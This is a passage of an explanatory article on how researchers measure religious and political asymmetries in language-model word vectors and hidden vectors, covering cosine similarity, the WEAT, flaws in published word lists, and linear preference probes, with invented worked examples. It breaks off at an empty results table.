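# Measuring political and religious bias in language model representations, and whether it reflects the training text

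## What a language model's representations are and what counts as an asymmetry in them

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The model turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and researchers call these vectors the model's representations. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. People write about different religions and parties in different ways, so the vectors for "Christianity" and "Islam", or for "socialist" and "conservative", can lie at different distances from the vectors for "good" or "honest". Such a difference between comparable groups is an asymmetry.

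Whether an asymmetry is a bias depends on what we compare it with, and there is no standard comparison. Anthropic, which tests its Claude models for political even-handedness, conceded that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia. "Cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. A list of such counts for a word already works as a crude word vector.

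Later methods learn shorter lists, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. The best-known one, word2vec, starts by giving every word a random vector. As it goes through the text, it moves each word's vector toward those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly drawn words, so "apricot" might move toward "jam" and away from "Tolstoy". It uses no definitions and no labels marking words as positive or negative. If "fanatic" often appears near the name of one religion and seldom near another, training will pull the first name toward "fanatic" more than the second.

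Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. One multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, and that "good" were (4, 3), Religion A (3, 4) and Religion B (0, 5). All three have length 5. The cosine similarity of A and "good" is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and that of B and "good" is (0×4 + 5×3) / 25 = 0.60. A is therefore closer to "good" than B is, which is the simplest kind of asymmetry.

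Doubling A to (6, 8) would leave its cosine at 0.96, because cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length. This is useful because count-based methods give frequent words longer vectors, and a religion shouldn't score higher merely because English speakers mention it more.

### Hidden vectors and layers

A word vector is the same in every sentence, so a word with several meanings has one vector for all of them. "Liberal" has the same vector whether it describes a senator or a large helping of food. "Conservative" can refer to a British political party or a branch of Judaism, so a measurement that uses its vector can mix political and religious associations.

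Current language models start from fixed vectors and then rework them in context. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that came in, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

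new vector = old vector + attention result + feed-forward result

Each layer of the model outputs a hidden vector at each position in the text. The model turns the last layer's hidden vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. One token in one sentence therefore has 32 hidden vectors, or about 131,000 numbers, so a researcher comparing two religions has to decide which layer to look at.

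Researchers also have to choose which position's vector to use. In models that write text, attention lets a hidden vector draw on earlier positions but not later ones. If a name spans several tokens, only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole name, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use that one in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*. In the question "Which is more positive, Islam or Judaism?", the vector for "Judaism" can carry traces of "Islam", but not the reverse. The order of the names could produce an asymmetry by itself, so Tang and colleagues swapped the order at random.

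A word's hidden vector can change a lot from one sentence to another. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden vectors of the same words in many different sentences, using three early language models. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variation among that word's hidden vectors. The models were much smaller than today's, so the exact share may not carry over. Still, it seems unwise to refer to the hidden vector of "Islam" without specifying the sentence.

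The same experiments showed that hidden vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words point in roughly the same direction. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. In those middle layers, Religion B's 0.60 from the example above would be about average for two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average for random words before interpreting a cosine.

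### Probes

Researchers cannot interpret a vector of 4,096 numbers by eye, so they often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from its hidden vectors. To predict party, for example, they collect speeches by politicians of two parties, run them through the language model, record the hidden vectors at one layer, and train the probe to tell the parties apart. They then test the probe on speeches that were not used in training. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

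Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one party if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden vectors along which party varies. Researchers deliberately keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to infer the party from faint cues, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

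A good probe shows that the information is present in the model's vectors, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the fact that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so nothing connects what the probe finds to what the model does with its vectors. A probe might recover a speaker's party perfectly from numbers that have no influence on the model's next word.

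### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, developers train the model on up to tens of trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token more likely next time. Nearly all of the model's associations between words can first form at this stage. In the 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin warn that people in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of this text, which skews models toward their perspectives.

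Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not very good at answering questions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Developers train it on example instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where a person or another model has marked the better one, and now also on problems with checkable answers. The example responses include polite refusals of improper requests.

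It matters here whether post-training rewrites the model's vectors or mostly changes how the model uses them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. The direction that separates true from false statements was much the same before and after, but the direction associated with refusing had changed. They did not look at religion or politics, so it is only a guess that an association between a religion and "good" would survive post-training as the truth direction did. Anyone can repeat the comparison for other properties, and an asymmetry already in the base model cannot have come from post-training.

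Studying a model's hidden vectors requires access to its weights. Some developers publish them, but with a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders see only the answers. Public knowledge about hidden vectors therefore comes mostly from open-weight models.

### Why researchers look past the answers

A chat model that declines to say which of two religions is more positive may still represent one more positively than the other. Mistral 7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, declined when Tang and colleagues asked it to compare groups. They then applied a preference probe, which uses the hidden vectors of two words to predict which one the model treats as more positive. The probe picked branches of Christianity in 58.1% of their comparisons, branches of Islam in 52.1% and branches of Judaism in 40.0%. With no asymmetry, each figure would have been about 50%.

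Something similar happens with answers alone, if the question is indirect enough. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on standard bias tests but showed stereotyped associations on tests modelled on psychologists' tests of unspoken attitudes. Religion was among the affected categories, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. All eight open-weight models showed more bias when characteristic cues hinted at a person's group than when the question named the group, at least when the context left the right answer open. These tests examine only what the models write, so they provide no evidence about hidden vectors. But their results do make an unbiased answer to a direct question rather weak evidence that no asymmetry exists.

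It is also unsafe to infer a model's answers from its vectors. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and their post-trained versions on a task with known answers, whether a person or an AI wrote a given German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. The answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, and post-training made them worse on average. On another task, judging whether statements containing "not" are true, every model's vectors held the right answer, but several base models failed to use it. Post-training corrected the answers on that task. So a model's vectors can hold a distinction that is missing from its answers or even reversed in them, and post-training can make the answers match the vectors more or less closely. Someone who finds an asymmetry between two religions in the vectors still has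 to test whether it appears in the answers.

### Four yardsticks

In an invented example, two religions, A and B, have equally many followers. A researcher compares how strongly a model's hidden vectors link each religion with charity, and the link is stronger for A in 60 of 100 comparisons. Whether this shows bias depends on the baseline used for comparison. Here are four possible baselines, with invented values for each.

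| Yardstick | What the 60 is compared with | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | An even split between the two religions | 50 | Biased toward A |
| Training text | Share of passages linking either religion with charity that name A | 60 | Accurate |
| The world | A's share of what the two religions actually give to charity | 70 | Biased toward B |
| Public opinion | Share of survey respondents who consider A the more charitable | 45 | Biased toward A |

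Under the equal-treatment standard, comparable groups should get the same result, whatever anyone has written or believes about them. Anthropic applies this standard to a model's answers by sending it paired prompts from opposing political sides and checking whether it answers one side better or more willingly than the other.

A model is accurate relative to its training text if it reproduces the pattern in that text. If the researcher had measured 75 where the text has 60, the model would show amplification, meaning an asymmetry stronger than the one in the text.

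The world yardstick can be used only when there is a fact to compare an asymmetry with. Such a fact exists, at least in principle, for charitable giving and for Laubrock's question of who wrote a text. There is no fact a researcher could look up about whether Christianity is more "good" than Islam, so the yardstick can't be used for that asymmetry or for many others that people measure.

How closely a model matches public opinion depends on whose opinion is measured. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2025) compares chat models with both their training text and surveys about 32 US Supreme Court cases. One case concerned bans on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of all respondents, 53.6% agreed with the Court that states cannot prohibit these gatherings, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A model that sided with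 the Court in half of its answers would be close to the public as a whole but more than 20 points away from either party.

The table puts comparisons between vectors, passages of text, sums of money and survey answers on a single scale from 0 to 100, but 60 does not mean the same amount of asymmetry in each. A win in a comparison of vectors is a different kind of quantity from a passage in a corpus, so a researcher needs a way to measure both in the same units before saying that a model is as asymmetric as its training text, or more so.

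## Choosing the words and comparing their vectors

To compare how a model represents two religions, a researcher first chooses group words, such as "church" and "mosque", and attribute words, such as "honest" for good and "cruel" for bad. The researcher then uses cosine similarity to measure how close the vectors for each group's words are to those for each set of attribute words. The calculation takes a few lines of code and seldom goes wrong, but the word lists are often flawed. In some published lists, the choice of words largely determines the result.

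### Group words and attribute words

One word per group is too few, because it may have other meanings: "Christian" is also a first name, and "cross" can mean angry. With several words per group the stray meanings partly average out. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) uses six for each religion:

| Christian | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|
| christianity | islam | judaism |
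| christian | muslim | jewish |
| church | mosque | synagogue |
| bible | koran | torah |
| priest | imam | rabbi |
| cross | star and crescent | star of david |

These lists are fairly good because nearly every word has a counterpart of the same kind in the other list. If one list held buildings and the other held political movements, a difference between them might only show that people write more warmly about buildings. The last row is the weakest because "cross" has everyday meanings that "star and crescent" lacks, and some sets of word vectors contain only single words, so they have no vector for "star and crescent".

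The attribute words need the same care. The survey takes 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from a 1998 psychological study, which used them to compare European-American with African-American names. The pleasant words include "heaven", "miracle" and "paradise", and the unpleasant ones include "bomb" and "evil". Such words are a problem when comparing religions, because "church" may lie close to "heaven" only because both are religious words, and the vector for "bomb" will reflect war reporting. It would be sensible to repeat the comparison without such words and see whether the result holds. Tang and colleagues kept attribute words and group words apart for this reason, because a positive list containing "reform" would favour "reformationist", whatever the model associates with the Reformation.

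Political lists can fail in the same ways. For example, a left-wing list might contain "liberal", "progressive" and "social democrat", and a right-wing list might contain "conservative", "nationalist" and "fascist". The right would then come out as more negative in almost any vectors trained on English, mostly because of the word "fascist".

### Lists that build in the result

*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (Kadan et al., 2023) counted how often words for three religions appear in the same sentence as words for emotions. Its list of 99 Christian words includes neutral names with no connection to Christianity, such as "clemson" (a university in South Carolina), "carolina", "collins", "caldwell" and "jim". Its list of 122 Muslim words includes the names of terrorists and terrorist groups, such as "taliban", "osama", "laden", "qaeda" and "isis".

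They compiled the lists from six earlier works and added inflected forms. The odd names seem to come from one of the six, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), since the same rare words appear in both. Liang and colleagues started with six matched triplets much like those in the table above. They used the differences between the vectors in each triplet to compute the main directions along which the religions differ, then ranked the whole vocabulary along those directions and printed the top 100 words for each religion. "Clemson" and "Carolina" scored high for Christianity in GPT-2's vectors, and "Taliban" and "Osama" scored high for Islam.

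This suited Liang and colleagues, who were looking for words that might carry a stereotype so that they could reduce its influence on the model's output. Human judges found 32% of the top words for Islam severely negative. But if someone reuses the ranking as a list of group words, their test will define Islam by what the model associates with it, and will find the same associations again.

The choice of words can skew the counts. Kadan and colleagues' "fear" words include "terror" and "threat", so a news sentence about the threat from the Taliban counts as a link between Muslims and fear. The Christian list has "christmas", "santa", "carols" and "easter", which often appear in cheerful sentences. The Muslim list has "ramadan" but not "eid", the feast that ends it. In a sample of the web text used for GPT-2, fear made up 36% of the emotion matches for Muslim words and 17% for Christian words,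 while joy made up 25% and 48%. Part of that gap may well be real, but finding out how much would require repeating the count with matched lists.

In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) wrote their lists by hand, and these lists have different faults. They take a biased comment from the forum site Reddit, swap the group word for its counterpart, and compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions. For Muslims and Christians, the pairs include "muslim" and "christian", which are suitable, but also "arabs" and "americans". Most Muslims are not Arabs, some Arabs are Christians, and some Americans are Muslims. A model that treats the two words differently may be responding to nationality or ethnicity. Another pair is "islamism", a political movement, and "christianity", a religion.

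Barikeri and colleagues took their negative attribute words from stereotypes in sociological studies, then looked for loose opposites to serve as the positive list. They chose "conservative" as the opposite of "radical", so anyone who uses this list to measure political bias will count "conservative" as a good word. "Rich" is on the negative list and "poor" is on the positive one. In the lists for Jews and Christians, the supposedly positive words include "dummy", "careless" and "neglecting".

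Researchers reuse such lists. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) repeats nearly all of these attribute words in a list on Islamophobia, including the misspelling of "veil" as "viel". In vectors trained on web text, "viel" probably represents the German word for "much". The paper also lists "arab" twice among its Muslim words.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered the word lists, or seeds, used in earlier bias research and traced where they came from. Researchers often reused a list made for one purpose in a quite different setting, with little documentation. Case studies on three collections of English text showed that properties of the seeds could change the measured bias. Antoniak and Mimno conclude that researchers have to document and test seeds before relying on them for anything sensitive.

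Tests that use whole sentences also have this problem. Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four well-known test collections built from pairs of contrasting sentences. They found that it was often unclear which stereotype a pair was meant to measure, or whether it expressed one at all. Kadan and colleagues found a related fault in one such collection. One sentence described African Americans as not very ambitious, and its partner described European Americans as very ambitious. The pair differs in both the group and the word "not", so either could cause a difference in the model's response. Kadan and colleagues rewrote the pairs so that only the group changed.

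Researchers can take the attribute words from a large published dictionary, so that no single word matters much. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to count emotional words. European-American names were still more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American names were, as in earlier tests with short lists, but there was no clear difference between men's and women's names. Researchers can also have a language model propose the group words. The instructions in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) include examples of what to leave out, such as "terrorist" for Muslims and "judgmental" for Christians. Its examples of good words also need checking, because it lists "nun" as a Buddhist word, while in most English text a nun is a Catholic.

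A handmade list also covers only the groups its author thought of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generates tests automatically, partly because an American expert might not think to test for caste through Indian surnames. Automatic lists seem useful for finding which groups to look at, and a person can then write matched words for those groups.

### The association test

The usual way to turn the cosines into one result is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan modelled it on the Implicit Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to time how quickly people pair concepts. If people sort flowers with pleasant words faster than they sort insects with pleasant words, psychologists infer that those people associate flowers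 with pleasantness. The WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of speed.

Each group word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two groups:

effect size = (average score of group A − average score of group B) / standard deviation of the scores of all group words

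The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. When the lists are of equal length, the effect size can range from −2 to 2, and 0 means no difference between the groups.

An example with invented vectors shows all the steps. Religions A and B have two words each, one for its followers and one for its temple. There are two pleasant words, "good" (1, 0) and "kind" (0.8, −0.6), and two unpleasant ones, "bad" (0, 1) and "cruel" (−0.6, 0.8). Every vector has length 1, so the cosine between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

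| Group word | Vector | good | kind | bad | cruel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, followers | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.352 | 0.816 |
| A, temple | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.240 |
| B, followers | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B, temple | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | −0.352 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.816 |

For A's followers, the average cosine with the pleasant words is (0.96 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.78. With the unpleasant words it is (0.28 − 0.352) / 2 = −0.036. The score is 0.78 − (−0.036) = 0.816.

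Group A averages 0.288 and group B −0.288, a difference of 0.576. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.601, so the effect size is 0.576 / 0.601 = 0.96. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of words. Some software divides by three, which would give an effect size of 0.83. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large.

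But with only four words, chance could easily produce such a difference. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) justifies a second step, the permutation test, on the grounds that a large effect size may only reflect how the vectors happen to be spread out. The researcher pools the group words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way (six ways for four words), and checks how often a split gives a bigger difference than the original grouping.

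| Scores assigned to A | A's total minus B's total |
|---|---|
| 0.816 and 0.240 | 2.112 |
| 0.816 and −0.240 (the real split) | 1.152 |
| 0.816 and −0.816 | 0 |
| 0.240 and −0.240 | 0 |
| 0.240 and −0.816 | −1.152 |
| −0.240 and −0.816 | −2.112 |

One of the six splits scores higher than the real one, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. If the real split is also counted, as many statisticians would do, the p-value is 2/6. Either way, the example is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, despite its large effect size. If the real split is counted, no test with two words per group can reach that threshold, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. Three words per group allow 20 splits, and six allow 924. Long lists have too many splits to try them all, so *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) uses 100,000 random ones.

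*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft by the same team, gives the detailed results. The team used a ready-made set of vectors called GloVe, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and took every word list from earlier studies of people to avoid inventing their own. Flower names were more closely associated with pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below one in ten million. The 1998 study had found an effect size of 1.35 in 32 people. European-American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Vectors made with word2vec from news articles also gave large effects throughout.

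People are known to prefer flowers to insects, so this result shows that the method can recover a known attitude from text alone. That gives some reason to trust the test on names, where people don't agree on what the answer should be.

### What the effect size leaves out

The WEAT borrows its statistics from psychology, but they mean something different here because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out, the subjects are words, not people. A p-value from the test concerns whether the difference would hold up if the same words were assigned to groups differently. It doesn't measure how much attitudes varied among the people who wrote the text.

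It also assumes that each word is separate evidence, which inflected forms are not. Suppose we add the plural of every word in the example above, and each plural has the same vector as its singular. We have learned nothing new, and the effect size stays at 0.96. But there are now 70 possible splits, of which only 5 beat the real one, so the p-value drops from 0.17 to 0.07. A few more spelling variants would make it "significant". A result from a long list padded with "muslim", "muslims", "mohammed" and "muhammad" is therefore less certain than its p-value suggests.

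The effect size also doesn't show how large the differences between cosines are. If every score in the example were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the effect size would still be 0.96. Researchers should therefore also report the average scores, so that readers can distinguish a model that places two religions far apart from one that separates them only slightly but very consistently.

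The effect size also depends on which words are treated as the groups. The survey with the six matched words per religion reverses the usual roles, scoring pleasant and unpleasant words by their closeness to the two religions. In the invented example, the difference between the averages stays at 0.576, but the spread is now that of the attribute words, which is only 0.292, so the effect size doubles to 1.97 with the same cosines. Neither version is wrong, but their effect sizes can't be compared, because the usual one tests whether the difference is consistent across religious words and the reversed one tests whether it is consistent across pleasant and unpleasant words.

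The choice of attribute words also affects the result. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested one set of names with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words from the psychological literature. The older, longer list gave an effect size of 1.50, and the newer one gave 1.28. The association ran in the same direction with both lists, but a difference of 0.2 between two studies of religion might mean only that they used different lists. The WEAT may also have a more basic flaw. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

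### What distance measures found for religion and politics

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used distances between vectors to track attitudes over time. For religion, they trained separate vectors on New York Times articles from successive three-year periods between 1988 and 2005, and compared how close words about terrorism were to words for Islam and to words for Christianity. The association with Islam strengthened after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The method stayed the same while the articles changed, so the shift is hard to explain by anything but the articles. However, terrorism is a narrow attribute, and a newspaper that reported the attacks in neutral language would still have used words about terrorism and words for Islam together more often.

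The WEAT compares two groups at a time. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini and colleagues (2019) introduce a measure that covers several groups at once, including Christians, Muslims and Jews. They average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each group word and each set of attribute words. A result of 1 means that the group words have, on average, no similarity to the attribute words, which they treat as the absence of bias.

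I doubt that this average measures an asymmetry.

 

Suppose two religions both have a cosine of 0.2 with every attribute word, pleasant or unpleasant. The measure registers bias, although the model treats the two religions identically. Now suppose one religion has a cosine of 0.2 with every pleasant word and −0.2 with every unpleasant one, and the other religion has the reverse. The cosines cancel out, so the measure registers no bias.

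In *‘Thy Algorithm Shalt Not Bear False Witness’*, Schlender and Spanakis (2021) applied the WEAT, the average distance and a sentiment measure to the same three religions in three widely used sets of word vectors. For the sentiment measure, they trained a classifier to separate positive from negative words, used it to rate the religious words, and calculated how unevenly the negative ratings were spread across the three religions. In every column of the table, 0 means no measured bias.

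| Word vectors | WEAT | Average distance (gap from 1) | Sentiment measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.39 | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| GloVe | 0.68 | 0.168 | 0.260 |
| ConceptNet | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

ConceptNet is the most biased set by the WEAT and the least biased by the other two measures. The cancelling described above could explain its low average distance, and small but consistent differences could explain its high WEAT score, but the published figures don't show whether either explanation is right. A claim that one model has more religious bias than another therefore means little unless it specifies the measure. The evidence for the direction of the bias is somewhat firmer. In word2vec, the classifier rated words for Islam as negative more often than words for Christianity or Judaism.

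Schlender and Spanakis also scored analogies, which were a popular way to illustrate bias at the time but are a poor way to measure it. "Christian is to judgmental as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.247, close to the 0.271 of the harmless "Muslim is to Islam as Christian is to Christianity". But "Christian is to astronomy as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.270. The candidates came only from lists of stereotypes and attribute words, so "terrorist" had a good chance of appearing.

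Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested several popular sets of word vectors against large published lists of positive and negative words. Islam, non-religiosity and conservative political orientation all had comparatively negative associations. Because the lists were long, a few odd attribute words affect the result much less than they would in a test with 25. Most earlier work had looked at gender and ethnicity, and testing only for those expected biases would have missed the political one.

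Together, these studies make it fairly likely that word vectors trained on English text from the 2000s and 2010s placed Islam closer to negative words than they placed Christianity. The evidence from distances is much thinner for politics. All of this evidence concerns fixed word vectors, which differ from the vectors a chatbot computes when it processes a sentence.

### From words to sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May et al., 2019) adapts the WEAT to models that produce a vector for a whole sentence. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into a nearly empty sentence, such as "This is [word]" or "They are [word]", so that any difference comes from the inserted word. The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in the WEAT.

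The test detected some known biases but not others, and its scores were sensitive to details in ways that led May and colleagues to suspect that its assumptions fail for such models. A SEAT result that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The p-values also warrant caution because placing one word in several templates produces nearly identical sentences, the same problem as with the plurals.

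Liang and colleagues object that people don't write sentences like these, so they collected real ones instead. In almost 950,000 sentences from encyclopedia articles, reviews, forums and television dialogue, they found only 1,176 usable contexts for religion, and nearly half of those contained the word "church". The real sentences are more natural than templates but don't treat the religions as evenly, because most are about one religion.

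Cosine is also less reliable for hidden vectors. It ignores vector length, which removes one effect of word frequency, but frequency still affects it in another way. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, compared cosines from BERT, an early Google language model, with human judgments of similarity. The cosines were too low for words that were frequent in the training text, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

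English text mentions Christianity far more often than Sikhism. Even if people judged both equally similar to "good", the cosine for Christianity could be lower because the word is more common. The WEAT score subtracts one average cosine from another, so an error that affects pleasant and unpleasant words equally will cancel. It won't cancel if the pleasant words are also more common than the unpleasant ones, as "good" and "love" are more common than "filth" and "vomit". A careful researcher will match the attribute lists for frequency, and the group words too as far as the language allows. They will also run the test on pairs of neutral words with the same difference in frequency, to measure the effect of frequency alone.

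Even with matching, cosine similarity treats every part of a vector the same way, whether or not that part has anything to do with good and bad. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to learn from examples which parts matter.

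## Training a probe that reads preferences between pairs of words

Tang and colleagues wanted to know which of two words a chat model treats as more positive, even when the model refuses to answer. They trained a probe on comparisons that chat models answer readily, such as "happy" against "sad", then applied it unchanged to religions and ideologies. If the probe picks one religion more often than another, its vectors differ from the other's in roughly the way that the vectors for "happy" differ from those for "sad".

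### Recording the vectors

For every pair of words, the researcher uses the same prompt to tell the model not to be prejudiced, ask a question such as "Which is more positive: happy or sad?" and request a one-phrase reply. The researcher records the hidden vectors of the two words while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything, so the vectors are available even if the model then refuses to answer.

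The vectors come from the middle layer. Tang and colleagues tried every layer on harmless pairs and found that probes worked best between 30% and 60% of the way through the model, where they were right 95% of the time, compared with 84% in the other layers. On average, the best layer was almost exactly halfway through. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, and their published example code uses layer 15.

Other properties may be clearest in other layers. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studied word pairs with a customary order, like "salt and pepper", and found that the strength of that custom was easiest to recover from middle-to-late layers. Anyone adapting the method should therefore search again for the best layer, using pairs with known answers, because choosing a layer by its results on religions would let them pick the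 result they wanted.

### From two vectors to a preference

The probe uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It works much like a chess rating. Each competitor has a score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the probe, a word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden vector h:

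score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The probe learns only the weights θ. Training adjusts them to make the correct answers to the training pairs as probable as possible.

Suppose each hidden vector had only two numbers and the training set were a single pair, "happy" (0.8, 0.3) and "sad" (0.2, 0.6). Both weights start at 0, so both words score 0 and the probe gives "happy" a 50% chance. "Happy" is higher on the first number and lower on the second, so training raises the first weight and lowers the second. When the weights reach (2, −1), "happy" scores 2×0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3 and "sad" scores 2×0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2. The difference is 1.5, which gives "happy" an 82% chance.

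The researcher then freezes the weights and puts two religions, A and B, into the prompt. Suppose A's vector is (0.9, 0.4) and B's is (0.5, 0.2).

| | First number × 2 | Second number × −1 | Score | e^score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion A | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 4.06 |
| Religion B | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.23 |

The probability that A is preferred is 4.06 / (4.06 + 2.23) = 0.65. That is above one half, so A wins the comparison.

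One of Tang and colleagues' training sets has only about 400 pairs, but the probe for Mistral has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the model's vectors. With so many weights, the probe can almost certainly order every training pair correctly. Doubling all the weights will then fit the pairs even better, and doubling them again will improve the fit further, so no set of weights is best. Tang and colleagues argue that chance can't affect their probe because this kind of training always arrives at the same best weights, but here the result depends partly on how and when training stops. The effect may be small, and a researcher can easily check it by training the probe several times with different settings.

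### The training pairs and their labels

Tang and colleagues built three sets of harmless pairs:

- 50 moral actions, such as helping, against 50 immoral ones, such as stealing
- 150 positive emotions against 150 negative ones
- 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, where the larger number counts as the more positive

They set aside a fifth of each for testing.

Training also requires a label for which word in each pair should be preferred. For LLaMA 2, CodeLLaMA and Mistral, the labels were each model's own answers to the prompt. The other models' answers weren't coherent enough, so their labels were based on how people had sorted the words into positive and negative.

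Training on the model's labels can produce a different probe from training on human labels. If a model rates "pity" as more positive than "pride" and the human list ranks them the other way round, each probe will learn the ordering in its own labels. The probe trained on the model's labels is better suited to finding out what the model treats as positive. The probe trained on human labels finds where the model's vectors separate words that people consider good from words they consider bad, which is closer to what the association test measures.

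A model's answers can be less accurate than what a probe reads from its vectors, so using those answers as training labels can introduce errors. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) used language models to judge texts, and linear probes recovered the judgments more accurately than the models' answers did. For example, a model that is bad at comparing negative numbers will give its probe some wrong labels.

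Tang and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two kinds of probe. But each model had only one kind, so when Mistral and GPT-J differ on a religion, the labels could be part of the reason.

The number pairs are an odd choice for studying religion. A probe trained on them learns which number is larger, but it contributes a third of every win rate in the paper. Averaging over three such different sets should make the quirks of any one matter less. This works only if the model represents "more positive" in a similar way for feelings, deeds and numbers. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some independent evidence for a shared representation. It reports that in a range of models, many kinds of judgment fall along one dominant direction, including judgments about what is good and what is true. If goodness and truth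 share a direction, a religion could also score well because the model links it with truth rather than with happiness.

### Accuracy on pairs with known answers

Before turning to religion, Tang and colleagues tested the probe on the harmless pairs they had set aside. They used thirteen models from six families, ranging from GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, to the largest LLaMA 2, with 70 billion. For comparison, they ran the association test on the same vectors. This test picks the word that is closer to the positive training words and further from the negative ones.

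Averaged over models and layers, the probe made 27% fewer errors than the association test. The advantage varied a lot between the three sets:

| Pairs | Probe | Association test |
|---|---|---|
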